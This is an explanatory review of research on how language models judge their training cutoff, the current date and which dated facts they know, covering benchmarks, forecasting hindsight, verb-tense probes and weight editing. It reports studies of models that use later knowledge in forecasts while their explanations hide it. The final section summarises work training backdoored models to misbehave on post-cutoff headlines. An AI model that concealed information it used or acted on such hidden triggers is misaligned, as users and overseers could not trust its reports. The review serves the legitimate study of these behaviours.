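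The comparison with the base model is the least decisive, because post-training could also improve a model's ability to reason about its own knowledge. A researcher could test for borrowed dates directly by training a model on many invented documents about other chatbots whose cutoffs all fall in, say, March 2022. If the model then gave March 2022 as its own cutoff, it would be repeating what it had read about other models. Berglund and colleagues' experiment with Pangolin shows that a few hundred paraphrases can be enough to change a model's behavior.

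Researchers can't run these training experiments on a closed model, but they can vary the question. A model that has memorized a reply to "what is your knowledge cutoff?" may give a different date when asked for the latest month from which it remembers any news. If the two answers agree with each other across many wordings, and with the quiz, the model is more likely to be inferring its cutoff than reciting a memorized date. Repeating the question also helps. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave both September 2021 and 2023, which are at least fifteen months apart, suggesting that it has no settled belief about its cutoff.

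### Asking for today's date

Shankar asked models for today's date and compared their answers with the cutoffs from the multiple-choice quiz. The two are "fairly correlated", so models with more recent knowledge tend to name a later date. Shankar left out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API inserts the real date into every request.

The correlation is only limited evidence that models can identify their own cutoffs. It would be perfect even if every model gave a date exactly one year too early. Newer models also learn from newer text, including text about more recent models. If each model gave its predecessor's cutoff, newer models would give later dates even if none could identify its own cutoff.

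The diagonal line in Shankar's chart shows where the date a model gives as today's equals the measured end of its knowledge. Shankar describes a model below the line as thinking it is living in its own past. A model on the line is also behind, because it treats the end of its knowledge as the present. Shankar estimates that the knowledge of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards ends in late December 2025. If one of these models had given that as today's date when the post appeared on August 10, 2026, it would have been more than seven months behind. The date would also have been more than three months before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

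A model that corrected for the time since its cutoff would be well above the diagonal, so the distance above the line measures how well a model places itself in time better than the correlation does. A fair test would score how far the model's answer is from the actual date when the question is asked.

Prompts can interfere with answers about today's date even more than with answers about cutoffs, because many templates insert a date automatically and some insert an old one. *The Date You Didn't Set* notes that the template for Llama 3.1 uses July 26, 2024 unless the developer supplies another date. A Llama 3.1 model that copied this date would give the same answer in 2024 and 2026. The study also examined 16 papers that ran models whose templates insert the current date. None reported the date in its prompts, and code released with three of them could insert a fixed date from 2025. A model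 that gives the wrong date may therefore be accurately repeating one from a prompt that neither the user nor the researcher has seen.

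## Whether models can tell which dated facts they know

A model that gives the right cutoff can still be wrong about whether it knows a particular dated fact, such as the inflation rate for June 2023. A developer can teach the model a single cutoff date in post-training or include it in the prompt, but can't do the same for every fact the model has learned, so the model needs some way of assessing which facts it knows.

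*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* introduces FinDendro, a benchmark that compares the facts a model gets right with the facts it claims to know. It is intended for people who test models as forecasters on old financial data. Because a model may remember the outcomes it is asked to forecast, testers might discard every fact it claims to know, but this works only if the claims are accurate.

### Four questions about each fact

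FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. They are 1,353 monthly values of series such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The researchers use each figure as first published. A little over half of the facts date from 2021 or later, when the tested models' cutoffs fall.

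The researchers turn each fact into four multiple-choice prompts and send them separately. For inflation in June 2023, the candidate values are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and 3.0% is correct.

1. The value prompt asks what inflation was and offers the four values.
2. The recall prompt lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. A model can therefore choose 3.0% while denying that it knows the figure.
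3. The predict prompt asks for a prediction of June 2023 inflation. It again lists each value twice, once for a model that already knows the outcome and once for a model that doesn't.
4. The dated prompt repeats the predict prompt but first tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023, and to answer as it would on that date.

A model could get many of these facts right without remembering them, because most figures change little from month to month. The researchers therefore count a numerical fact only if picking the option closest to the previous month's value gives the wrong answer, which excludes 47% of the numerical facts. The June 2023 inflation figure stays in because inflation had been 4.0% in May, so a model that relied on the old figure would wrongly choose 3.4%. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers calculate accuracy separately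 for rises, cuts and holds, then average the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" therefore scores only a third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which blind guessing would score about 27%.

The researchers then turn the answers into two dates. The effective cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold:

threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy on 2015–2020 facts − chance)

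For a model that gets 80% of the 2015–2020 facts right, the threshold is 0.27 + ½ × 0.53, or about 54%. The claim boundary is the date after which a model stops saying it knows dated facts. It is the last quarter in which the model's rate of such claims in the recall prompt stays above half its 2015–2020 level.

### Under-claiming and over-claiming

The table gives the main results for six models. Accuracy comes from the value prompt on the controlled facts, and the rate of claims comes from the recall prompt on all 2,226 facts.

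| Model | Accuracy | Claims to know | Accuracy on facts it claims | Accuracy on facts it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

When GPT-5 claims to know a fact, it is nearly always right, but its denials are much less informative. It is correct on 61% of the facts it says it doesn't know (last column), with 75% accuracy on those from before its effective cutoff and 33% on later ones. Removing only the facts GPT-5 claims to know would therefore leave many that it can still answer in a forecasting test. The two small Qwen models instead overclaim, saying they know about 70% of the facts, with accuracy not far above chance.

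Comparing a model's accuracy on facts it claims to know with its accuracy on facts it says it doesn't can overstate how well it can tell which facts it knows. A model that disclaims everything after its cutoff will show a large difference, even if it can't tell which earlier facts it knows. The researchers therefore also compare facts from the same period. On that measure GPT-4o does best, with accuracy 39 percentage points higher on the facts it claims to know. The difference is 28 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 18 for GPT-5, but only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose claims are only weakly related to which facts it knows.

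The two estimated dates also differ between models.

| Model | Effective cutoff | Claim boundary | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy falls to chance after mid-2021, but it continues to claim that it knows the figures for seven more quarters. It does know something about 2022, since its score on *LLMLagBench*'s news questions holds up until September 2023. It was probably trained on plenty of text about 2022 without learning that year's monthly exchange rates. A model that judged whether it knew a figure by how much it remembered about the period would over-claim in this way, though FinDendro doesn't test that explanation.

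Some models are also more willing than others to admit ignorance of any kind. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions that the models were unlikely to be able to answer. A quarter were about events after the models' cutoffs. The others were about invented people and places, very obscure facts, or documents with the answer blacked out. GPT-4o mini declined or hedged on 28% of the questions, the lowest share, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 86%, the highest. Models that scored well on events after their cutoffs also tended to score well on invented people and places, which don't involve dates. A model that rightly declines a question about next year's election may therefore be cautious in general rather than aware of its cutoff.

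### Why knowing the cutoff is not enough

GPT-5's claim boundary falls in the same quarter as its effective and stated cutoffs, and it disclaims knowledge of essentially every controlled fact after that quarter. By this measure, it identifies its cutoff accurately. It also disclaims knowledge of 46% of the earlier controlled facts (about 510), but answers about 380 of those correctly.

A cutoff can rule out later facts, but it can't show which earlier ones a model has learned. That depends on things like how often a fact appeared in the training text, which the model has no record of. If GPT-5 relied on its cutoff alone and claimed to know every earlier controlled fact, it would be right about 85% of the time. Instead, it claims to know 54% of them and is right on 95% of those, so it has some ability to judge individual facts. But it is cautious, and denies knowing hundreds of facts it would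 have got right.

Post-training may determine when a model declines to answer. In the OLMo2 experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, versions of the model trained with supervised fine-tuning refused 54% of the prompts about recurring facts, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answers these versions did give tended to be closer to the cutoff, which suggests the refusals weren't random.

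### Do models know more than they say?

The researchers conclude that frontier models have more knowledge than their answers show, but for most of the models the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

GPT-5's 76% accuracy and 38% rate of claims come from different sets of facts. On the controlled facts alone, the published breakdown implies that it claims about 45%. The 76% also includes lucky guesses. If a model either knows a fact or guesses blindly, the share it knows is

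(accuracy − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27)

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated share known | Claims on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 52% |

GPT-5 still claims to know far fewer facts than it does, and Llama-3.3-70B over-claims by much more than before. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o now claim about as many facts as they know, though DeepSeek-V3.2 is often wrong about which ones it knows. This calculation is rough because models can half-remember facts, and probably often do here.

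GPT-5 answers 59% of the share-price questions correctly but claims to know only 5% of the prices, while DeepSeek-V3.2 answers 49% correctly and claims to know 2%. Accuracy and claims are much closer in all four large models for the Federal Reserve's decisions, where the only possible answers are up, down and unchanged. A share price is exact to the cent, so "I know this value" is a strong claim. Choosing the right price is easier, because the four options are about one typical monthly change apart. Intel closed January 2021 at $55.51, and GPT-5 chose that price while denying that it knew it. A model that vaguely remembered Intel trading in the mid-fifties could choose the same price, and its denial would be accurate.

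Other research confirms that models can recognize answers they can't produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) found that, for an average of 7.2% of questions, a model scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate but failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in stronger models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when asked in several different ways. Recall failed most often for less popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% of the stored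 facts from the most-viewed pages.

"Knowing" a fact can mean recognizing it among four options or producing it unaided. GPT-5's denials may be fairly accurate in the second sense. FinDendro could test this with price questions that have no options, or with wrong options a few cents from the right one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) takes another approach, giving a model only the first token of an answer and letting it supply the rest. The distinction hardly matters for testing forecasts, because even a vague memory of a price gives the model an unfair advantage.

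The claim boundary also depends on the rule used to find it. When the researchers lowered the threshold from halfway to a third of the way up from chance, the estimates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one calendar quarter, but the gap between GPT-4o's effective cutoff and its claim boundary grew from one quarter to six. Llama-3.3-70B's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, so it is the only one of the four models with good evidence of claiming to know facts from well after its effective cutoff.

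### Telling a model that it is an earlier date

Forecasting researchers sometimes tell a model to answer as if it were a date in the past. FinDendro tests this with a dated prompt. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fall from 39% of outcomes with the ordinary predict prompt to 1% with the dated one, while its accuracy barely changes, from 76% to 75%. Claims fall from 33% to 4% for GPT-4o and from 63% to zero for Llama-3.3-70B, again with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rise from 37% to 46%, which FinDendro doesn't explain.

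Nobody knew June's inflation rate on May 31, so a model that plays along with that date should deny knowing it, and the drop in claims isn't a failure of self-knowledge. But the model should also choose the right answer less often. GPT-5 labels 99% of its answers about controlled facts from before its effective cutoff as predictions, and 82% of those predictions are correct. On later facts, which it actually has to predict, it gets 39% right.

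Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, studied which kinds of knowledge a model can set aside. They told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o that their memories ended in a given year, then asked three sets of questions:

- 675 questions about facts that had changed, such as who the US president was.
- 303 questions about words that were new or had changed their meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
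- 689 questions about the indirect effects of later events. A model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it can't know that the pandemic will delay them to 2021.

The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on changed facts and 70% of the time on words, but only 19.2% of the time on indirect effects. Reasoning models did much better on indirect effects. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of those questions, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3, perhaps because it had room to work out that without the pandemic, the Olympics would have taken place on schedule.

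The 19.2% is probably too low. For changed facts and indirect effects, the researchers count a success only when the instruction changes the model's answer. A model that never learned of the Olympic delay therefore fails, because it answers 2020 with or without the instruction. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same material but kept only the indirect-effect questions that every tested model got right without a cutoff. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the earlier study.

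Asai and colleagues also found a better instruction, which had the model state its cutoff in one short sentence and recall relevant dated facts in another before answering. On a stricter measure, which requires the correct answer for the earlier date, it raised GPT-4o's success rate on indirect effects from 51% to 66%. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later events.

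They then asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from the year of the event to nine years earlier. The new instruction raised its average score from 72% to 89.5%. A model could get a perfect score on this test by always answering "no", so the result is better evidence that the model followed the instruction than that it forgot the events.

### Hindsight in forecasts

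A model can avoid mentioning later events and still use what it knows about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had resolved before the cutoffs of all nine models tested, and the others after. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and scored their probabilities by squared error. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, as human forecasters did. Instead, it closed 48% of the gap between the two sets.

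When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the remaining gap was larger for reasoning models (0.097) than for the others (0.067). Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written explanations mentioned nothing from after the cutoff, so the absence of such mentions is poor evidence that a forecast didn't draw on later information.

In *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), two Bank of Russia economists describe a way to check forecasts without waiting for new events. They gave a model the US interest rate, growth and inflation for a real date, such as May 15, 2005, and asked for a forecast a year ahead. They told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt gave the same figures and restriction but said that today was February 15, 2030. A model that obeyed the restriction would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should look the same.

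The test covered Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences between forecasts made with the real date and with the 2030 date were especially clear around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the figures for November 2008 carried their real date, the models usually interpreted them as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation. Kimi-K2 often cited the financial stress of the time, which it had been told to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often mentioned no real events and sounded reasonable on their own, but it drew different conclusions from the same figures when the date was 2030.

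A date could affect a forecast for other reasons. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month. But they still differed greatly from its forecasts for the same month of 2030, and changing only the future date usually had a much smaller effect than switching between a real date and 2030. The models might also have confused the date of the forecast with the earlier date at which their knowledge was supposed to stop. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test with the two dates the same, and all three models failed again. That test can't always separate hindsight from ordinary knowledge of the period, but Qwen3 was almost certainly using hindsight when, forecasting from August 15, 2008, it cited the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

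Naming a past date may even make hindsight worse by reminding the model of what happened next. In *HindsightBench*, Jia put false dates on real economic data, 66 months away from the true ones, and asked models which way markets would move. If a model relied on the data, its pessimism should have followed the true dates. Claude Haiku 4.5's followed the false ones. The difference in pessimism between crisis months and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date. All six of the 2026 models tested showed a significant effect of this kind, and none of the three 2024 models with usable results did. (A year in the prompt can also change the tense of a model's verbs, which is a separate effect.)

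The surest way to keep later knowledge out of a forecast is to train a model only on text from before the chosen date. FinDendro includes 11 such models, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. Those with a reported size have 1.3 to 1.55 billion parameters. All 11 score between 25% and 30% on facts from before their cutoffs and on facts from after them. They know too little about the economy to show whether a large model trained this way would be better at telling which facts it knows.

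## Two separate notions of the current year inside a model

In English, "In 1960 there" usually leads to "was", while "In 2060 there" leads to "will" or "is". Language models learn this pattern, so the year at which a model's verbs change tense gives an estimate of the present that doesn't require asking the model for a date. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared this estimate with the year models name when asked. The two are usually close in a finished assistant, but they come from different stages of training, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

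### Reading the year from the verbs

The researchers put each year from 1950 to 2050 into the prompt "In [year] there" and record how likely each next word is. They add up the probabilities of "was" and "were", then those of "is", "are" and "will". The associative current year is the first year for which the second total is larger:

associative current year = first y for which P(is, are, will | "In y there") > P(was, were | "In y there")

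Suppose a model gives the past forms 60% and the present and future forms 35% after "In 2022 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2023 there". If the past forms are also more likely for every earlier year, the model's associative current year is 2023. Present and future forms count together because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events. On average, the five words account for more than 90% of the probability in every model tested, so ignoring other words loses little.

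The declarative current year is the year a model gives when prompted for the current year. The researchers average the years a model gives across ten prompts and round the result. A base model gets text to continue, such as "Today, the year is", and an assistant gets a question or instruction, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

The verbs also changed tense with six other templates, so the associative year doesn't depend on one phrase. The researchers then tried twelve pairs of sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2015" and "The party is fun in 2015". These pairs are weaker evidence because both versions become more likely as the year approaches the cutoff and much less likely after it. That pattern may only show that the training text seldom mentions later years.

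### How close the tense comes to the cutoff

Across 13 base models, the associative year differs from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. The perplexity method is off by an average of 2.71 years, though it is designed to identify the version of Wikipedia a model knows best rather than the end of its data. Adding a month to the associative prompt, as in "In [year] [month] there", reduces the average error slightly, to 0.75 years.

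| Model | End of training data | Associative year | With the month | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 | March 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 | March 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 | February or March 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 | June 2019 |
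| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 | October 2018 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 | May 2019 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, verb tense gives a date of April 2023, eight months before the stated cutoff, while perplexity gives May 2019. Verb tense also gives April 2023 for the two small Llama 3.2 models. On the news quiz in *LLMLagBench*, the scores of Llama 3.1 8B drop in March 2023, so two quite different methods give dates about a month apart for the end of its knowledge. This agreement may be partly luck, because the quiz date depends on model size and the verb-tense date apparently doesn't.

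OLMo2-7B is the outlier. Its associative year is only one year late, but when the prompt includes months, the change of tense moves to January 2029, five years after the data ends. The paper doesn't explain why. This model accounts for more than half the total error in the monthly test, and the other twelve miss by less than five months on average.

The 13 models tested cover only about six bodies of training text, because five were trained on versions of the Pile, three are Llama models with the same cutoff, and two are OLMo2 models.

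Whole years are a coarse unit too. A model with data to January 2023 and one with data to December 2023 would both get a perfect score for 2023. Anthropic's three published dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 span eight months, so a test that is typically off by ten months couldn't distinguish between them. Like the perplexity method, the test also requires access to the model that outsiders don't have.

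The test also works only in a language with tenses. Chinese verbs don't change form between past and future, so Chinese needs a different test. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a model on Classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then measured the ratio of its prediction error to a modern model's on histories compiled later. The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. It began to rise before 1840 because historical records, like web text, lag behind events. The court chronicles that dominate the later training material end in 1820, and officials compiled those of the next reign only in 1856.

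### Where the associative year comes from

The associative year follows the text a model learns from in pre-training. OLMo2-1B's associative year is 2021 after the first stage of pre-training, on general web text, and 2023 after the second, on curated text. OLMo2-7B's moves from 2022 to 2024. Verb tense counts in the two collections of text shift in the same direction. Across many training checkpoints of the smaller model, the year stayed fairly steady within each stage, changed between stages, and persisted through post-training.

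A likely explanation is that the tense of text about a year changes as time passes. People write about 2022 in the future tense in 2021, in the present tense during 2022, and in the past tense in 2023. A collection that ends in late 2023 contains many years' worth of "In 2015 there was" but less than one year's worth of "In 2022 there was". Past-tense mentions of 2022 may not yet outnumber the others, which would make the associative year slightly early. It is early for eight of the 13 models, right for four and late for one.

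This would also explain why verb tense is a better guide than perplexity. A page from 2018 that other sites have copied a thousand times makes a model much better at predicting the wording of 2018. But the page probably contains little about 2022 in any tense, so the copies hardly affect the year at which the tense changes.

A relatively small amount of newer text, added late in training, moved the associative year by two years. The associative year therefore seems to reflect the newest text that a model was trained on intensively, even if most of what the model knows is older. If a developer builds a new model on an old one and adds recent text at the end, using the associative year to measure the cutoff could make the model's knowledge look more current than it is.

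### Where the declarative year comes from

A base model doesn't answer "what year is it?" consistently. After pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers vary widely across prompts, and it gives each a low probability, but after supervised fine-tuning it answers 2023 every time. The table compares Ai2's versions of the model with two that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The spread is the standard deviation of the answers across prompts.

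| Version of OLMo2-1B | Most common year in that stage's data | Year named | Spread in years | Probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first pre-training stage | 2008 | 2015 | 2.3 | 4% |
| After second pre-training stage | 2010 | 2011 | 15.0 | 6% |
| After Ai2's fine-tuning | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 60% |
| Researchers' fine-tuning, unchanged data | 2023 | 2023 | 0 | 48% |
| Researchers' fine-tuning, years removed | none | 2021 | 0 | 19% |

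The training data for OLMo2 ends in 2023, and 2023 is also the most common year in its fine-tuning examples. The model could therefore name 2023 either because it has learned to infer when its training data ends or because that year appears so often in the fine-tuning examples. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers changed the examples.

First, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The resulting model still answered consistently, but with 2021. So learning to follow instructions is enough to make a model give one year consistently, though not the same year as before. The paper doesn't explain why the answer was 2021. That was the model's associative year after the first stage of pre-training and the year of ChatGPT's much-quoted early cutoff, but the experiment doesn't show that either fact influenced the answer.

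Second, they kept all the examples and added a constant to every four-digit number. They trained eight models this way, with shifts of −35, −18, −15, −6, +6, +18, +35 and +200 years. Seven gave exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was off by one year. The model trained with a shift of +200 years gave the current year as 2223, although its training data contained nothing written after 2023.

This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that post-training can determine the date a model gives, regardless of what the model knows about recent events. It makes it more plausible that some wrong self-reported cutoffs come from post-training. Because the experiment shifts every year at once, it doesn't show whether a model picks up the most common year or learns from a few examples in which an assistant states the date.

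In OLMo2, both notions of the current year fall close to the end of the training data. Neither accounts for the months between then and the model's release, or for the time since release. A developer could evidently correct the declarative year by fine-tuning the model on later dates. When the dates were shifted by six years, the model gave the year as 2030, one year past the target of 2029.

### Tracing the two years through the network

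The researchers then looked for the parts of OLMo2-7B that produce each answer. For the associative year, they swapped pieces of the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads a prompt:

1. Run the model on "In 2040, there", for which it predicts a present or future verb.
2. Run it on "In 1950, there" and save the activations at the last token of the year.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace one component of the activations with the value saved from the second.
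4. Check whether the model now predicts a past verb.

To find which component to swap, the researchers trained a search procedure on about 20,000 pairs of prompts, with years from 1000 to 4000. The procedure looked for the single direction in the activations for which the swap works best, and found one in layers 4 to 22. Swapping a random direction gave the intended result only 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs in which both years require the same tense. The procedure found nothing in a network with random weights, so the search itself wasn't creating the effect.

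The direction is mostly specific to years. Swapping in activations from phrases such as "In summary there" didn't reliably change the tense. Swapping in activations from numbers in sums did change it in the early layers, with success rates above 90%, but the effect faded in later layers. The network apparently first represents 1953 as a number that could be a year and only later uses context to distinguish years from other numbers.

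This direction encodes whether the year mentioned in the prompt is past, not a stored value for the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare the process to recalling facts, with the network looking up the tense for 1950 much as it looks up the capital of France. On that account, there may be no single place where the model stores "2023" and uses it to set the tense of its verbs. The present would just be the point in a long list of years where the associated tense changes.

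For the declarative year, the researchers used a cruder test. They switched off part of the network's computation at one word of the prompt, five layers at a time, and measured how much the named year changed. For the associative year, this test gave results consistent with the swaps, with the year itself mattering most in the early layers and the last word in the late ones. For the declarative year, the important places differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". Often the first word of the prompt mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because attention in these networks tends to collect on the first token whatever it is.

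The researchers conclude that the declarative year has no consistent mechanism. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the associative year has one, because they ran a trained search for the associative year but only the switching-off test for the declarative year. They identify the model only as OLMo2-7B and report using worked examples in the prompt to get it to give a year, which suggests a base model. If so, they looked for the mechanism before fine-tuning had given the model a settled answer.

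### Trying to change the year

If a model had only one notion of the present, changing that notion would change both the year the model gives as current and the tense of its verbs. Researchers tested this with three methods on versions of OLMo2-1B.

The simplest method was the system prompt "The current year is [target year]", tested with every target from 1900 to 2250. A model fine-tuned with a similar line in its prompt named the target year in 94.6% of cases. But its associative year, the one implied by its verbs, matched the target in only 1.7%, or about six of the 351 years. These matches are close to coincidences, because the associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target. A model trained without such a line named the target year in 50.7% of cases, and its associative year matched in 1.4%.

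The second method was the fine-tuning on shifted years. The third was weight editing, which directly changes a small part of the network to alter what it associates with a word or phrase. One edit used a technique called ROME to target the single statement "The current year is". Another used a related technique called MEMIT to target the tense associated with each of many years. The table shows the associative year after each attempt.

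| Target | Date in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the declarative year | Edit to the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 2023 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2022 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2020 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2022 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2020 | 2223 |

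The declarative year, by contrast, lands on the target or within a year of it with the first three methods, while editing the tenses leaves it at 2022 or 2023. So each edit changes the notion of the year it targets and barely affects the other. A developer who wanted to change both could try making both edits, or editing the tenses and putting the date in the prompt.

Fine-tuning affects verb tense more than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers count one match in eight and say the associative year falls back to about 2020 for distant targets, but it reached 2050 when the target was 2058. Fine-tuning moved the year forward by decades, failing only for the very distant 2223, but never moved it back before 2020. Moving it back may be harder because the model would have to unlearn many past-tense sentences about years such as 2010, whereas it has read little about 2040.

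The forward moves look less impressive on a second measure, which scores how well the tenses for all years fit the target, with zero as a perfect fit. A model that gave past and non-past verbs equal odds for every year would score about 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. The fine-tuned models all did worse than this, scoring 0.81 for 2029, 1.24 for 2041 and 1.52 for 2058. The associative year records only the first year at which the more likely tense changes, so it can be close to the target even when many of the tenses around it are wrong. The edits to the tenses scored 0.10 or less.

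The researchers repeated the first method on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families to see whether prompts work better on newer and larger models.

| Model | Declarative year matches target | Associative year matches target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
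| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen3.5 4B and 9B show the same split as OLMo2-1B, but more sharply. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 2B, however, match the target more often with their verbs than with the year they name, slightly in one case and clearly in the other. The largest Qwen model also gets the tense exactly right for more than half of the targets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompts can't affect the associative year.

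The scoring adds to the confusion. An answer counts only if it matches the target exactly, so if the year implied by a model's verb tenses moved from 2023 to 2098 when the target was 2100, the model would get no credit. The declarative year is an average over ten prompts, some of which ask for a story. One story set six years from the target is enough to make the average miss the target, which might explain why Gemma 3 27B does so much worse than Gemma 3 12B. Average errors, which the researchers report for OLMo2-1B, would be more informative.

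All of these are small or medium-sized open models, far behind the leading models of late 2026. In both families, accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with size, so there is no trend to extrapolate to larger models. The experiments on mechanisms, fine-tuning and editing cover only OLMo2.

### Other traces of time in a model's activations

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell past events from events after the model's training. The probes were right about 90% of the time. The researchers were studying backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. They trained models to misbehave on news headlines from after the models' cutoffs, and found that adding a direction associated with dates to the activations changed how often the models misbehaved.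 Further safety training was effective at removing the behavior from the modestly sized models they tested.

If a probe can tell events before the cutoff from events after it, the model's activations differ between the two groups, but the model may not represent the later events as being in the future. Headlines from after the cutoff contain unfamiliar names and combinations of names, and a probe could rely on that unfamiliarity alone. Made-up headlines about 2015 would help to test this, because they would be unfamiliar but about a time before the cutoff.

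Familiarity may carry information about time. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people, with invented names replacing the real ones so that the model couldn't rely on pre-training. Probes then distinguished names learned in the first stage from names learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probes had never seen. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probes were still 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, a model taught in two stages and then trained to report which stage a name came from answered correctly about 80% of the time.

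Information about training order wouldn't let a model date the events it has read about, because developers usually shuffle pre-training text. It might help a model tell material from the last stages of training apart from the rest, which is the kind of evidence it would need to date its own training period. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only fairly small models on artificial facts, and they don't claim that models use this information without being trained to.

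Other studies have found components tied to particular times. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified parts of the attention mechanism that help models recall facts specific to a given date. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, broke the activations of three small models into thousands of simpler features. Some responded to particular years, and others to subjects from a certain period, such as the coronavirus pandemic. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of year-specific features in the middle layers grew as the year in the prompt approached and passed the cutoff. Suppressing 31 features that respond to years in general shifted the model's answers away from those that fit the year in the question and towards those that would fit "most recently" instead.

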